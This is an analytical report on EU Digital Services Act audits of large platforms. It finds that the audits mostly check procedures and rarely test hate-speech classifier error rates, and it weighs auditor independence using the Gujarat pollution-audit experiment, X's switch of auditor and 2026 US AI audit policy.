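Audits required by the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) have so far mostly checked whether companies had suitable procedures and followed them. Under Article 37, very large platforms and search engines must hire an independent auditor at least once a year and give that auditor access to their data, documents and offices. This is far more access than outsiders get when they query a moderation service and see only its answers. An auditor with this access could measure how often a hate-speech classifier in use is wrong.

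### What the law requires

Article 37 applies to services that the European Commission has designated for reaching at least 45 million people in the EU in an average month. Designation is based on size and does not imply wrongdoing, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining VLOP*. By August 2026, ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox had also crossed the threshold.

The auditor checks a platform against the DSA's obligations and any EU code of conduct the platform has signed. EY's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), from the first round of audits, lists 65 applicable obligations, including those on reports of illegal content, complaints, advertising and children's safety. None sets a maximum error rate for moderation.

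The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). For each obligation, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- **Positive:** the platform complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the platform complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about the benchmarks that the platform set for itself.
- **Negative:** the platform did not comply.

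Each conclusion needs a "reasonable level of assurance", which the regulation defines as high but not absolute. An auditor who can't reach that level has to explain why. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

When a conclusion is not fully positive, the auditor can recommend changes, and the company must respond in a published implementation report. It may reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons. Albert describes in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* how X, after its first audit, declined to follow its auditor's recommendations on assessing risks to society, partly because the Commission was already investigating the same subject.

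### Five ways to gather evidence

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. They followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial statements. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard's five techniques for gathering evidence, which come from financial auditing. The examples in the last column are invented.

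| Technique | What the auditor does | Example for a hate-speech classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Examines records, policies, code or settings | Reads the rules for changing a threshold and looks for a signature on the last change |
| Observation | Watches someone carry out a procedure | Sits beside a reviewer who is working through flagged posts |
| Inquiry | Questions people who know the system | Asks engineers how they test a new version |
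| Confirmation | Gets evidence directly from a third party | Asks an outside contractor how many of its reviewers read Polish |
| Re-performance | Carries out a procedure again, independently | Has people relabel a sample of removed posts and recalculates precision |

Of these examples, only the relabelling would produce a new error rate. The others could show that a company has a sensible process for choosing its threshold, even if the classifier then removes many harmless posts.

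Solarova and colleagues argue that the techniques suit systems that change little. If every payment needed approval from two people last month, that is probably still true. But retraining can change how a classifier behaves even when the written procedure stays the same.

The delegated regulation goes further than the accounting standard in some respects. Auditors must analyse compliance with every obligation, including the part algorithms play in it, and must run tests wherever they have reasonable doubts about compliance. The platform must give them access to testing environments and may not interfere with their choice of sample. The sample should take account of any relevant concerns about vulnerable groups and minorities.

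An auditor could therefore draw a random sample of posts in each language, have native speakers label them, and publish recall and the false positive rate for each group. The regulation permits this kind of test but doesn't clearly require it, because an auditor who has no reasonable doubts can usually rely on analysis alone.

### What the reports reveal about classifiers

A positive conclusion in one of these audits does not mean that the platform's classifiers work. EY examined only certain aspects of some of YouTube's algorithms, and it gives no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of any of them. It explains that algorithms may not always work as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. EY also writes that its report is for Google and the regulators, and that YouTube's users should not rely on it.

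Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* reports similar statements in KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn. Holznagel considers these statements a surrender, since a suspicion that an algorithm is biased is a reason to test it. The auditors did examine some algorithms; EY, for instance, compared the code and documentation of YouTube's recommender system with the company's public description of it. That comparison can show whether the description is accurate, but not whether the system treats people fairly.

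The checks that critics quote from three of the first audits give an idea of the evidence:

- **Facebook:** EY inspected a report of illegal content sent through Facebook's own form and confirmed that the sender automatically got a receipt.
- **TikTok:** KPMG tested whether the system that screens advertisements blocks those containing banned keywords.
- **YouTube:** EY wrote that the system for telling minors from adults did so with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no accuracy figure and no description of how it had checked.

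The Facebook check covers a procedure. The TikTok check tests a filter, but it can't show how many harmless advertisements the filter blocks or how much differently worded abuse gets past it. The YouTube check concerns a classifier, though not one for hate speech, and readers can't judge the result without the numbers. None of the three tests a hate-speech classifier on labelled posts. Holznagel, who read most of the first-round reports, saw no sign of broad empirical testing in them.

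Article 14(4) of the DSA, the obligation most closely related to wrongful removals, requires platforms to enforce their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately. In the second round of audits, auditors gave no platform a negative conclusion on it. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) attributes this mostly to processes and controls that belong to other obligations. A platform could have these in place and still wrongly flag one in twelve harmless posts, as the PwC classifier did.

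Auditors did find many faults in moderation. These are the shares of negative conclusions on some of the relevant obligations:

| Obligation | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to challenge it (Art. 16(5)) | 15% | 43% |
| Decide on reports promptly, carefully and objectively (Art. 16(6)) | 36% | 14% |
| Explain restrictions to the users affected (Art. 17(1)) | 26% | 5% |
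| Tell people who complain about a decision the outcome (Art. 20(5)) | 15% | 24% |

The faults KPMG describes are mostly late or missing messages, incomplete explanations and undocumented procedures. They matter because a woman who reports a threat and never hears back can't challenge the decision to leave it up. But an auditor can find all these faults without judging whether that decision was right.

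### The duty to publish error rates

The DSA requires platforms to publish figures on the accuracy of their automated moderation. Article 15 covers accuracy and error rates, and Article 42(2) requires very large platforms to break accuracy down by each official language of the EU's member states. The delegated regulation requires the auditor to assess whether the published information is free from material errors and omissions. These requirements are the strongest legal basis for an auditor to examine a hate-speech classifier's results.

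In 2025, auditors gave three negative conclusions on Article 42(2) and seven positive ones with comments. Only nine of 21 platforms appear to have received a fully positive conclusion, based on KPMG's percentages. Auditors noted that some platforms had published no accuracy figures by language, and that some transparency reports did not match the companies' internal data. The share of negative conclusions on this obligation fell from 31% in 2024 to 14% in 2025.

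Meta (2024) reported that three findings from its first audit were about details missing from its transparency report, such as a breakdown of moderation measures by type of violation. Without that breakdown, readers can't separate action against hate speech from action against other violations, such as nudity.

Hebrew and Arabic are not official languages of any member state, so even full compliance with the rule on languages would not have produced the Hebrew figures that civil-society groups requested from Meta in 2024.

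Platforms can also define "error rate" in different ways. If a platform counts only successful appeals as errors, its rate leaves out every wrongful removal that nobody appealed. An auditor who checked only the arithmetic would miss this omission.

Since early 2026, platforms have had to use a common format for their transparency reports. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* (2026) explains that the first harmonised reports, covering the period from July 2025, were due at the end of February, and that the data must be comparable and machine-readable. This should make it much easier to compare two platforms' figures, but a fair comparison still requires knowing how each platform drew its sample and who decided which removals were mistakes.

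### Audits of the hate-speech code

The EU's Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online began in 2016 as a voluntary agreement and became part of the DSA framework on 20 January 2025. Signing is still voluntary, but the yearly audit now covers a signatory's commitments.

Seven very large platforms have signed, and KPMG summarises the first results:

| Platform | Overall opinion on the code in 2025 |
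|---|---|
| YouTube | Negative |
| LinkedIn | Positive with comments |
| Snapchat | Positive with comments (KPMG's inference from the individual conclusions) |
| Facebook and Instagram | None, because of Commission investigations |
| X | None, although the audit report mentions hate speech |
| TikTok | Not yet included |

Where auditors reached conclusions, the platforms did well on their terms and conditions, cooperation with other organisations and awareness campaigns. Results were more mixed on the commitment most relevant to this report, which is to review illegal hate speech and remove it where necessary.

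For YouTube and LinkedIn, the auditors tied their conclusions on this commitment to those on Articles 16(1) and 16(2) of the DSA, which cover how users report illegal content of any kind. YouTube's negative result is therefore probably better evidence about its reporting system than about whether its moderators and classifiers recognise hate speech. The result also covers little more than four months, from 20 January to 31 May 2025, according to Google's implementation report.

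Compact's article *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, based partly on KPMG's figures, predicts that all seven signatories will include the code in their 2026 audits.

### Two rounds of opinions and the start of a third

KPMG, which is one of the auditors, counted the opinions in both completed rounds. An improving trend reflects well on the system KPMG works in.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
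|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 19 | 23 |
| Positive conclusions on single obligations | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Reports with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

The last two rows are compatible because a single failure decides the overall opinion. If a platform had 65 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each, it would have a 98% chance of failing at least one. The overall opinion therefore barely distinguishes a platform with one late notification from a platform with many serious failures.

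Under the delegated regulation, a negative overall opinion requires a negative conclusion on at least one obligation. Auditors don't apply this rule consistently. X's second auditor reached no negative conclusions but still gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of Commission investigations. EY responded to the same problem at Facebook and Instagram by giving no overall opinion.

The improvement on single obligations is also hard to interpret. The three percentages for each year add up to 100%, so they evidently leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. For some platforms in 2025, that was nearly a fifth of all obligations. Suppose auditors reach 100 conclusions, 72 of them positive and 11 negative, and the next year reach no conclusion on five of the 11 obligations they had judged negatively. The negative share falls to 6% and the positive share rises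 to 76%, although no platform has changed anything.

This happened at X, at least, where a new auditor withheld conclusions on points the previous auditor had judged negatively. KPMG doesn't report how often it happened elsewhere. Some platforms did fix faults, and the second round included four newcomers, so the figures can't show how much moderation improved.

The third round is under way, but a complete count isn't possible yet because companies had not published all of their documents when Scott and Jahangir (2026) wrote *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* on 1 December 2026. Children's safety gets the most attention in the early reports. FTI Consulting, which audits Pornhub, found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running and rejected its reasons for not verifying ages across the site.

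The new reports also contain large numbers that are hard to use. TikTok says it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that it's unclear what share of all AI-generated videos this was. A count of removed hate speech has the same weakness, because it doesn't include the posts the platform missed.

### Whose benchmarks?

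The DSA uses many words, such as "timely" and "frequently", that someone has to define before an auditor can check compliance. In practice, the platforms have often defined them. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. For its Facebook audit, EY copied the text of each obligation as the criterion and added Meta's own definition if there was one.

Holznagel considered these definitions among the most useful parts of the report. Facebook defines "timely" handling of a complaint as handling it within 72 hours. The DSA also requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook's threshold starts at seven violations in a year, which leads to a 24-hour block in the country concerned. Someone could therefore post illegal hate speech six times in a year without reaching the threshold. An auditor who accepts this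 definition can confirm only that Facebook follows its own rule.

The delegated regulation is partly responsible, because it requires auditors to define their criteria using information that includes the platform's benchmarks. Holznagel argues that this can't override the DSA, which requires auditors to assess compliance with the law, not with a company's reading of it. If auditors interpreted the law themselves, their readings would differ, much as lower courts' readings do. Holznagel would welcome that, because open disagreement would help regulators and courts settle what the law means.

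Auditors' methods already differ. Solarova and colleagues compared how the first audits of four platforms handled the same rules on algorithms. One rule lets users change how a recommender system chooses content for them. EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after the settings were changed. For Facebook and Instagram, it confirmed that the setting existed and was easy to find. KPMG wrote that it couldn't get enough evidence about all the changes to TikTok's system during the year.

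TikTok got the worse result, which may reflect KPMG's candour or standards more than TikTok itself. Four reports are too few to establish a pattern, but they do show that readers can't safely rank platforms by their audit results.

Readers often can't tell how an auditor worked. KPMG found that some reports did not consistently specify how compliance with each obligation was tested. The published versions also omit confidential material, so some auditors may have done more than outsiders can see.

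Auditors are similarly cautious when they audit the yearly risk assessments, in which platforms must examine dangers such as the spread of illegal content. Albert reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented its assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. They seldom asked whether the platform had identified the right risks or whether the countermeasures worked. A platform could therefore rate its risk of missing hate speech as low and pass the audit, even if nobody had estimated how much it misses.

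### When the Commission is already investigating

In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations. These included the main duties on reports of illegal content, explanations for removals and handling of complaints, which matter most to people whose posts are wrongly removed or who are affected by posts wrongly left up. KPMG gave no conclusion on six of TikTok's obligations.

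Auditors call this a disclaimer of opinion. EY's reason was that the Commission was investigating Facebook and might hold "potentially significant contrary evidence" that EY had not seen. The European Contact Group, a coalition of large audit firms, recommends disclaimers in many such cases. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

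Holznagel objects that Article 37 contains no exception for obligations under investigation. The DSA lets companies remove sensitive information from the published report, but this doesn't justify skipping the audit. EY also stated that Meta had cooperated fully. Companies have at most a limited right against self-incrimination, and the auditors didn't invoke it.

The delegated regulation gives the auditors some support, since it allows that reasonable assurance may be impossible, in which case they should explain why. But it also requires an auditor with reasonable doubts to adapt the audit and gather the evidence needed. An open investigation seems a good reason for such doubts and therefore for more testing.

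EY's argument is also stronger for positive conclusions than for negative ones. Unseen evidence from the Commission could have overturned a conclusion in Facebook's favour, but if EY had found that Facebook ignored complaints, the Commission's files would be much less likely to prove the opposite. An auditor can reach negative conclusions during an open investigation, as FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, did on risk management.

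The gaps can last for years. In October 2025, the European Commission published preliminary findings on Facebook's and Instagram's systems for reports and complaints. On 30 November 2026, it made Meta's promises to improve those systems legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). That was about two years after EY published its disclaimers on the same subjects.

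Three days later, the European Commission made the kind of judgement that auditors have avoided. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that Meta did not properly assess the risk of scam advertisements, and that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through four yearly assessments. Meta can still contest this. The finding concerns the quality of the assessments, while in a procedural audit, auditors mainly check whether the company carried them out and documented them.

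### Testing with simulated users

Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests of how a platform's algorithms behave towards users. The auditor starts with a question and designs artificial users with chosen ages, interests and habits. Bots or hired people then play those users for days or weeks, while the auditor records what the platform shows them. Traditional audits would continue alongside these tests, because a bot can't examine a company's staffing or security.

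The paper's main example is the ban on advertisements that profile minors. One set of bots poses as users aged 14 to 17 and another as users aged 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests. Each bot uses the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The auditor then counts how many advertisements match each bot's interests. If the number isn't significantly lower for the bots posing as minors, the auditor would conclude, under the paper's method, that the platform is profiling minors.

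An auditor who treats the lack of a statistically significant difference as proof of guilt would find almost any platform guilty in a small test, because with only a few bots even a large difference might not be significant. The auditor needs enough bots to detect a difference of a size chosen in advance. A comparison with bots that have no particular interests would also help, because some advertisements will match a child's interests by chance.

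To test hate-speech moderation, the bots would have to post comments as well as read them. Shukla and colleagues did this on Twitch, but they depended on private streams, and Twitch kept banning their bots. An Article 37 auditor could ask for a testing environment, where no real user would see the abuse. The auditor would have to confirm that this environment used the same models and thresholds as the live platform. The delegated regulation counts errors in a testing environment as misstatements by the company.

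A simpler method is to report content and see what the platform does. Holznagel notes that testers sent platforms many reports under NetzDG, an earlier German law on illegal content. An auditor could report a mix of illegal and harmless posts in several languages, then measure how often the platform made the right decision and how quickly it replied.

Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that simulations have practical weaknesses. Someone has to build and maintain separate bots for each platform, scripted users behave less naturally than real ones, and other researchers often fail to reproduce the results. A test of posted comments would avoid some of these difficulties, since the auditor can resend exactly the same sentences after every update.

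## How independent can an auditor be?

Independence has several parts, and an auditor can have some of them without the others. Auditors under the Digital Services Act (DSA) can demand documents that university researchers never see, but they work for firms that the platforms choose and pay. The researchers have no obligations to the platforms, but they have very little access.

### Six ways to depend on a company

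An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to soften the findings. Even if somebody else pays, a company that can choose its auditor may look for one with easy tests. A company that sets the scope can get a good result even from a strict auditor, for example by limiting the audit to English when its Arabic classifier is weaker. The company can also restrict access by delivering documents late or banning the accounts that send test posts. If the auditor uses the company's tools, such as its labelled test set, the audit repeats whatever mistakes they contain. If the company can withhold or edit the report, people whose posts it wrongly removed may never hear about a bad result.

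| | PwC assessment | BSR's review of Meta | University tests of moderation services | DSA audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | PwC | Meta | The researchers or their funders | The platform |
| Who chooses the auditor? | PwC | Meta | The researchers choose themselves | The platform |
| Who sets the scope? | The assessors, starting from ALTAI | Meta's commission, on a subject the Oversight Board had recommended | The researchers | The law lists the obligations, but the platform often defines their terms |
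| Who controls access? | PwC, which had the model and its data | Meta, which opened documents and staff to BSR | The company, which can block testers | The platform, though the law obliges it to give access |
| Whose tools? | Public software and the team's own formulas, with the developers' labelled tweets | BSR's interviews and Meta's data | Public datasets and the researchers' own tests | The auditor's methods, often with the platform's benchmarks |
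| Who may publish? | The assessors published a paper | BSR published a report without Meta's data | The researchers | The platform must publish, but may remove confidential parts |

None of these auditors is independent of the company in every respect. University researchers come closest, but a company can still block their tests or withhold what they need to find the cause of a bias. The PwC team depended on PwC for almost everything. This dependence probably did less harm than it would at a platform, because the classifier was a prototype, and the team published several unflattering results about it. PwC arguably had more reason to want the assessment method to look useful than to want the classifier to look good.

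### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how an audit is affected by the auditor's dependence on its client comes from factories. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an auditor and send the regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when the plants lose control of the hiring. Working with the regulator, they randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system and kept the other 240 under the old one for two years.

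The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

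Under the old system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the sample, cost around 40,000. Some auditors presumably made up readings without taking measurements.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect the repeats. The table gives the share of readings within the legal limit. The figures for assigned auditors are sums of the paper's regression estimates.

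| | According to the auditors | According to the repeat measurements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| Auditor assigned and centrally paid | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Auditors under the old system also tended to report readings just inside the limit. For airborne dust, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements.

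Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported higher pollution at plants it had been assigned than at plants that had hired it, so the arrangement changed how the firms behaved. Better auditors volunteering for the new system would not explain this difference.

About six months after the last audits, average emissions at plants with assigned auditors were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system. A few extremely dirty plants in the latter group account for part of that difference, and capping their readings cuts it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

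Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The sample was too small for Duflo and colleagues to test the four parts separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that some parts would fail alone. Without checks, for instance, auditors could keep the higher pay or pass some of it back to the plant.

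The old system already had several popular safeguards. The regulator certified auditors and could revoke their certification for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors still reported more than a quarter of all readings as compliant when they weren't.

### How far the result transfers

Duflo and colleagues believe that every third-party audit market has the same conflict of interest, but caution that their results may not hold in other industries or countries. The biggest difference from audits of hate-speech classifiers is that Gujarat's auditors reported false numbers. There is no evidence that DSA auditors do this, and the main weakness of their audits is that they seldom measure error rates at all. If a central fund paid them but nobody required an error rate, they could keep checking paperwork instead.

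Repeat measurements are also harder for language. Suppose an auditor reports that a classifier wrongly flags 20 of 1,000 harmless Polish posts, and a second team, with its own sample, finds 60 of 1,000. Chance would almost never produce such a difference, but the two teams may honestly disagree about which posts are harmless. The second team should therefore relabel some posts from the auditor's sample, using the same written definition. A bonus for agreement could still encourage auditors to guess how the checkers will label posts, which would be a particular problem for posts in a minority dialect the checkers don't know.

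The number of audits matters less. About two dozen DSA audits a year are too few to measure the effect of random assignment as precisely as in Gujarat, but random assignment would still stop a platform from choosing a lenient auditor. However, auditors need more time to understand a platform than a boiler, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them to complex clients for longer than a year.

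They also consider whether large firms in a concentrated market would protect their reputations without any reform. The same could be true under the DSA, where three large firms did most of the early audits. But they think recent American history shows that concentration isn't enough to keep reporting reliable when regulators aren't watching.

Gujarat's regulator could shut a factory that broke a numerical limit. The DSA sets no maximum error rate for moderation, so an honest report that a classifier flags 10% of harmless posts in one dialect might not lead to any penalty.

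### X changes its auditor

The clearest test of the DSA's hiring arrangement so far concerns X, formerly Twitter. Its first audit, FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), found that X appeared to treat accounts with many followers or a verification mark differently from others. FTI couldn't get enough evidence to judge whether X handled reports of illegal content promptly and objectively. X's transparency report gave no error rates for automated moderation, which contributed to a negative conclusion.

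FTI was also the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce risks to society. According to Albert, FTI found that X had not properly analysed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. In one case, X said that a separate assessment existed but did not produce it. FTI also criticised X's treatment of its policy "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", under which X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X counted the policy only as a safeguard, but FTI expected it to consider whether the policy could also increase risks, since the posts stay online.

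X accepted some of the criticism. It says in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) that it had repaired faulty links to its contact forms, and promises to add the grounds for users' complaints to its next transparency report. It rejected the recommended process for enforcing rules consistently across accounts, arguing that context matters and that posts from accounts with many followers need priority because they can spread further. According to Albert, it also refused to follow the recommendations on risk, citing the European Commission's open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI.

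For the second audit, X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO followed the group's advice to withhold conclusions on matters under investigation. Its *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 75 requirements. BDO gave 51 of them a positive conclusion, with or without comments. Another 14 apply to situations that had not arisen, so BDO checked only the design of X's procedures for them. It gave no opinion on the remaining ten.

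| Subject | FTI Consulting, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing and reducing risks to society (Art. 34(2) and 35(1)) | Negative | No conclusion |
| Contents of the transparency report (Art. 15(1)) | Negative | Positive, with or without comments |
| Deciding on reports of illegal content promptly and objectively (Art. 16(6)) | No conclusion, for lack of evidence | No conclusion, because of the investigation |
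| Telling people the outcome of their reports (Art. 16(5)) | X complied | No conclusion, because of the investigation |
| Hate-speech code | X had not yet signed | Positive |

BDO relied on documents for its positive conclusion on the hate-speech code. It confirmed that X had public rules against illegal hate speech, a way to tell users about significant changes, and figures on its moderation, but it describes no test of whether X removes hate speech. Another part of BDO's report marks the codes of conduct "not applicable", and Compact notes that X did not report on the code commitment by commitment. This may be why KPMG's summary lists no overall opinion on the code for X.

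Albert sees the switch as an attempt to replace an inconvenient auditor with one that X could expect to withhold its opinions. In the second audit, nobody followed up FTI's findings on risk. If auditors keep withholding opinions during court appeals, those findings could go unchecked for years.

The change of auditor may also have an innocent explanation. The DSA doesn't require a platform to keep its auditor, and some other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically to protect independence. AliExpress changed its auditor in the same year. EY and KPMG had also withheld opinions on matters under investigation, so most of the large firms would probably have treated X the same way. X also lost a favourable conclusion on telling people the outcome of their reports under BDO's approach. The contract between X and BDO is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether price,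 staffing or something else led to the change.

The wider record gives some support to the innocent reading. Most of the first audits ended in a negative overall opinion, yet only two platforms changed auditors, so most platforms evidently tolerate negative opinions. Pornhub, for example, kept FTI after a negative finding.

X was the only platform whose auditor reached negative conclusions on risk, and it changed auditors within a year of rejecting those conclusions. The timing suggests that the conclusions led to the change, but doesn't prove it. Even without proof, any firm considering a negative conclusion on risk can see that the only auditor to reach such conclusions lost the client.

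A favourable audit can also help a company in a dispute with a regulator. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules. The text of the decision (European Commission, 2026) has a section on a claim, presumably made by X, about the independent audit's conclusions in the dispute over X's advertising archive.

### Remedies and what they cost

The DSA already restricts business ties between auditors and platforms. In its declaration of independence, FTI Consulting stated that the staff it assigned had done no other work for X in the 12 months before the audit and would do none in the 12 months after. It also stated that it had audited X under the DSA for no more than ten years and that its fee did not depend on the result. The ten-year limit is much looser than Gujarat's three years, and no auditor can reach it until the 2030s because the audits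 began in 2024.

Such limits place little burden on platforms, but they shrink the pool of possible auditors, because large consultancies often advise the same companies on other matters. They also leave hiring and payment in the platform's hands. A stricter limit on how long an auditor can serve could make things worse by giving a platform a regular excuse to replace a tough auditor with one it prefers. Rules could at least require a platform to explain why it changed auditors and let the outgoing firm comment. American listed companies already have to disclose a change of financial auditor and any disagreements that preceded it.

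**Random assignment and pooled funding** address the problem more directly. The Commission could collect a fee from each platform, draw an auditor from a list of qualified firms, and pay the firm itself. Platforms already pay the Commission a yearly supervision fee, so collecting another would not be hard. The draw would need conditions, because an auditor with no speakers of Palestinian Arabic should not be testing how a platform moderates it. Platforms could also no longer reject an auditor they considered incompetent, so they would need some way to object.

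The reform in Gujarat cost about $1,300 per plant and had estimated benefits of $7,300, though Duflo and colleagues describe that estimate as far from definitive. A similar reform would cost much more for a platform, because a second team would have to label thousands of posts in many languages to check the first team's error rates.

Accreditation could keep out auditors who lack the skills or have obvious conflicts. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, surveyed 152 people who audit AI systems or do closely related work. They recommend formal evaluation of auditors, possibly including accreditation. They also want companies to disclose the key findings of audits, and auditors to involve the people whom a system is most likely to harm. Disclosure seems the more important of these for hate speech, because other researchers can recheck a published error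 rate. Gujarat's certified auditors show that a certificate guarantees little if clients still choose and pay their auditors. Large firms can also afford accreditation more easily than a university group or a charity that represents the targets of abuse.

**Public auditors** would not need a platform's business. New York's state comptroller, for instance, found many problems in hiring audits that the city's own department had missed. Both offices are public, so public employment isn't enough. The comptroller's staff were examining another agency's work and had little reason to overlook its mistakes. Hate speech adds a further risk because governments want some posts removed and others left up. A public auditor who reported to a minister could be independent of the platform and still be under pressure to find that it removes too little criticism of the government. Such an auditor would need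 a fixed term and a protected budget.

Legal protection for outside researchers costs the state little. Tests like the one on Twitch can break a platform's terms of service. A law could protect testers who keep hateful test posts away from real users, handle personal data carefully and tell the company before they publish. Platforms would reasonably worry about spammers posing as researchers, so someone would have to decide who qualifies for protection.

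A legal right to access also needs enforcement. The DSA entitles qualifying researchers to a platform's public data, but about two years after opening its investigation, the European Commission found that X had not complied. That right doesn't cover sending test posts.

*Outsider Oversight* compares audits in finance, environmental protection and health, and concludes that audits are unlikely to make companies accountable without sustained attention to the institutions around them. This fits what happened in Gujarat, where honest reports changed little at plants that the regulator was unlikely to punish.

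### American policy in 2026

American lawmakers are now requiring audits before anyone has settled who may do them. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes laws that three states passed in 2026:

- **Illinois** requires developers of the most capable AI models to have a yearly independent audit, and sets rules on access to the results and their publication.
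- **California** will develop standards for auditors and set up a state register. Nobody outside the register may offer or conduct an AI audit.
- **Virginia** told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

The Coalition, a campaign group, advised on the Illinois bill and testified for the Californian ones, so it is not a neutral judge of them. Bramwell (2026) points out in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession the Illinois law relies on does not exist.

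The Illinois law mainly covers catastrophic risks, and nothing in these summaries suggests it would require anyone to test a hate-speech classifier. California's register could matter more, because if it defines an AI audit broadly, a university team might need to register before publishing a classifier's error rates. An exemption for unpaid research would avoid this.

The main federal instrument is the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They have set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could keep its promise just by signing a contract by the deadline.

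The Accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and outside checks on the quality of auditors' work. One of her examples of a conflict is a firm that helped design the controls it later assesses. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. In a Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another seller of audits argues that rules would also protect careful auditors from careless competitors.

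Both would gain from rules that favour established firms, but that doesn't make them wrong. The danger they describe is visible in Gujarat's market, where auditors offered reports for much less than it cost to measure anything.

Critics who don't sell audits worry more about companies' control over them. Writing for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the Accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Qualified auditors would not remove either objection, because a competent firm can still accept a contract that covers only the parts of a system that work.

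The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise. But it adds that reliable tests of what assessors want to know are notoriously hard to build, and independence alone doesn't solve that problem.

### Does independence cost access and expertise?

There is a serious argument that independence limits what an auditor can learn. The people who built a moderation system know it best, and they are more likely to explain it to someone they trust. BSR learned about Meta's missing Hebrew classifier and its mistaken hashtag block because Meta let it interview staff and read internal documents. The university researchers who tested commercial services from outside could only guess at the causes of some errors.

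In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed going further by placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, agrees that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. He also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. For hate speech, that would mean engineers, policy writers and people who know the dialects, and few organisations outside the platforms employ all of them.

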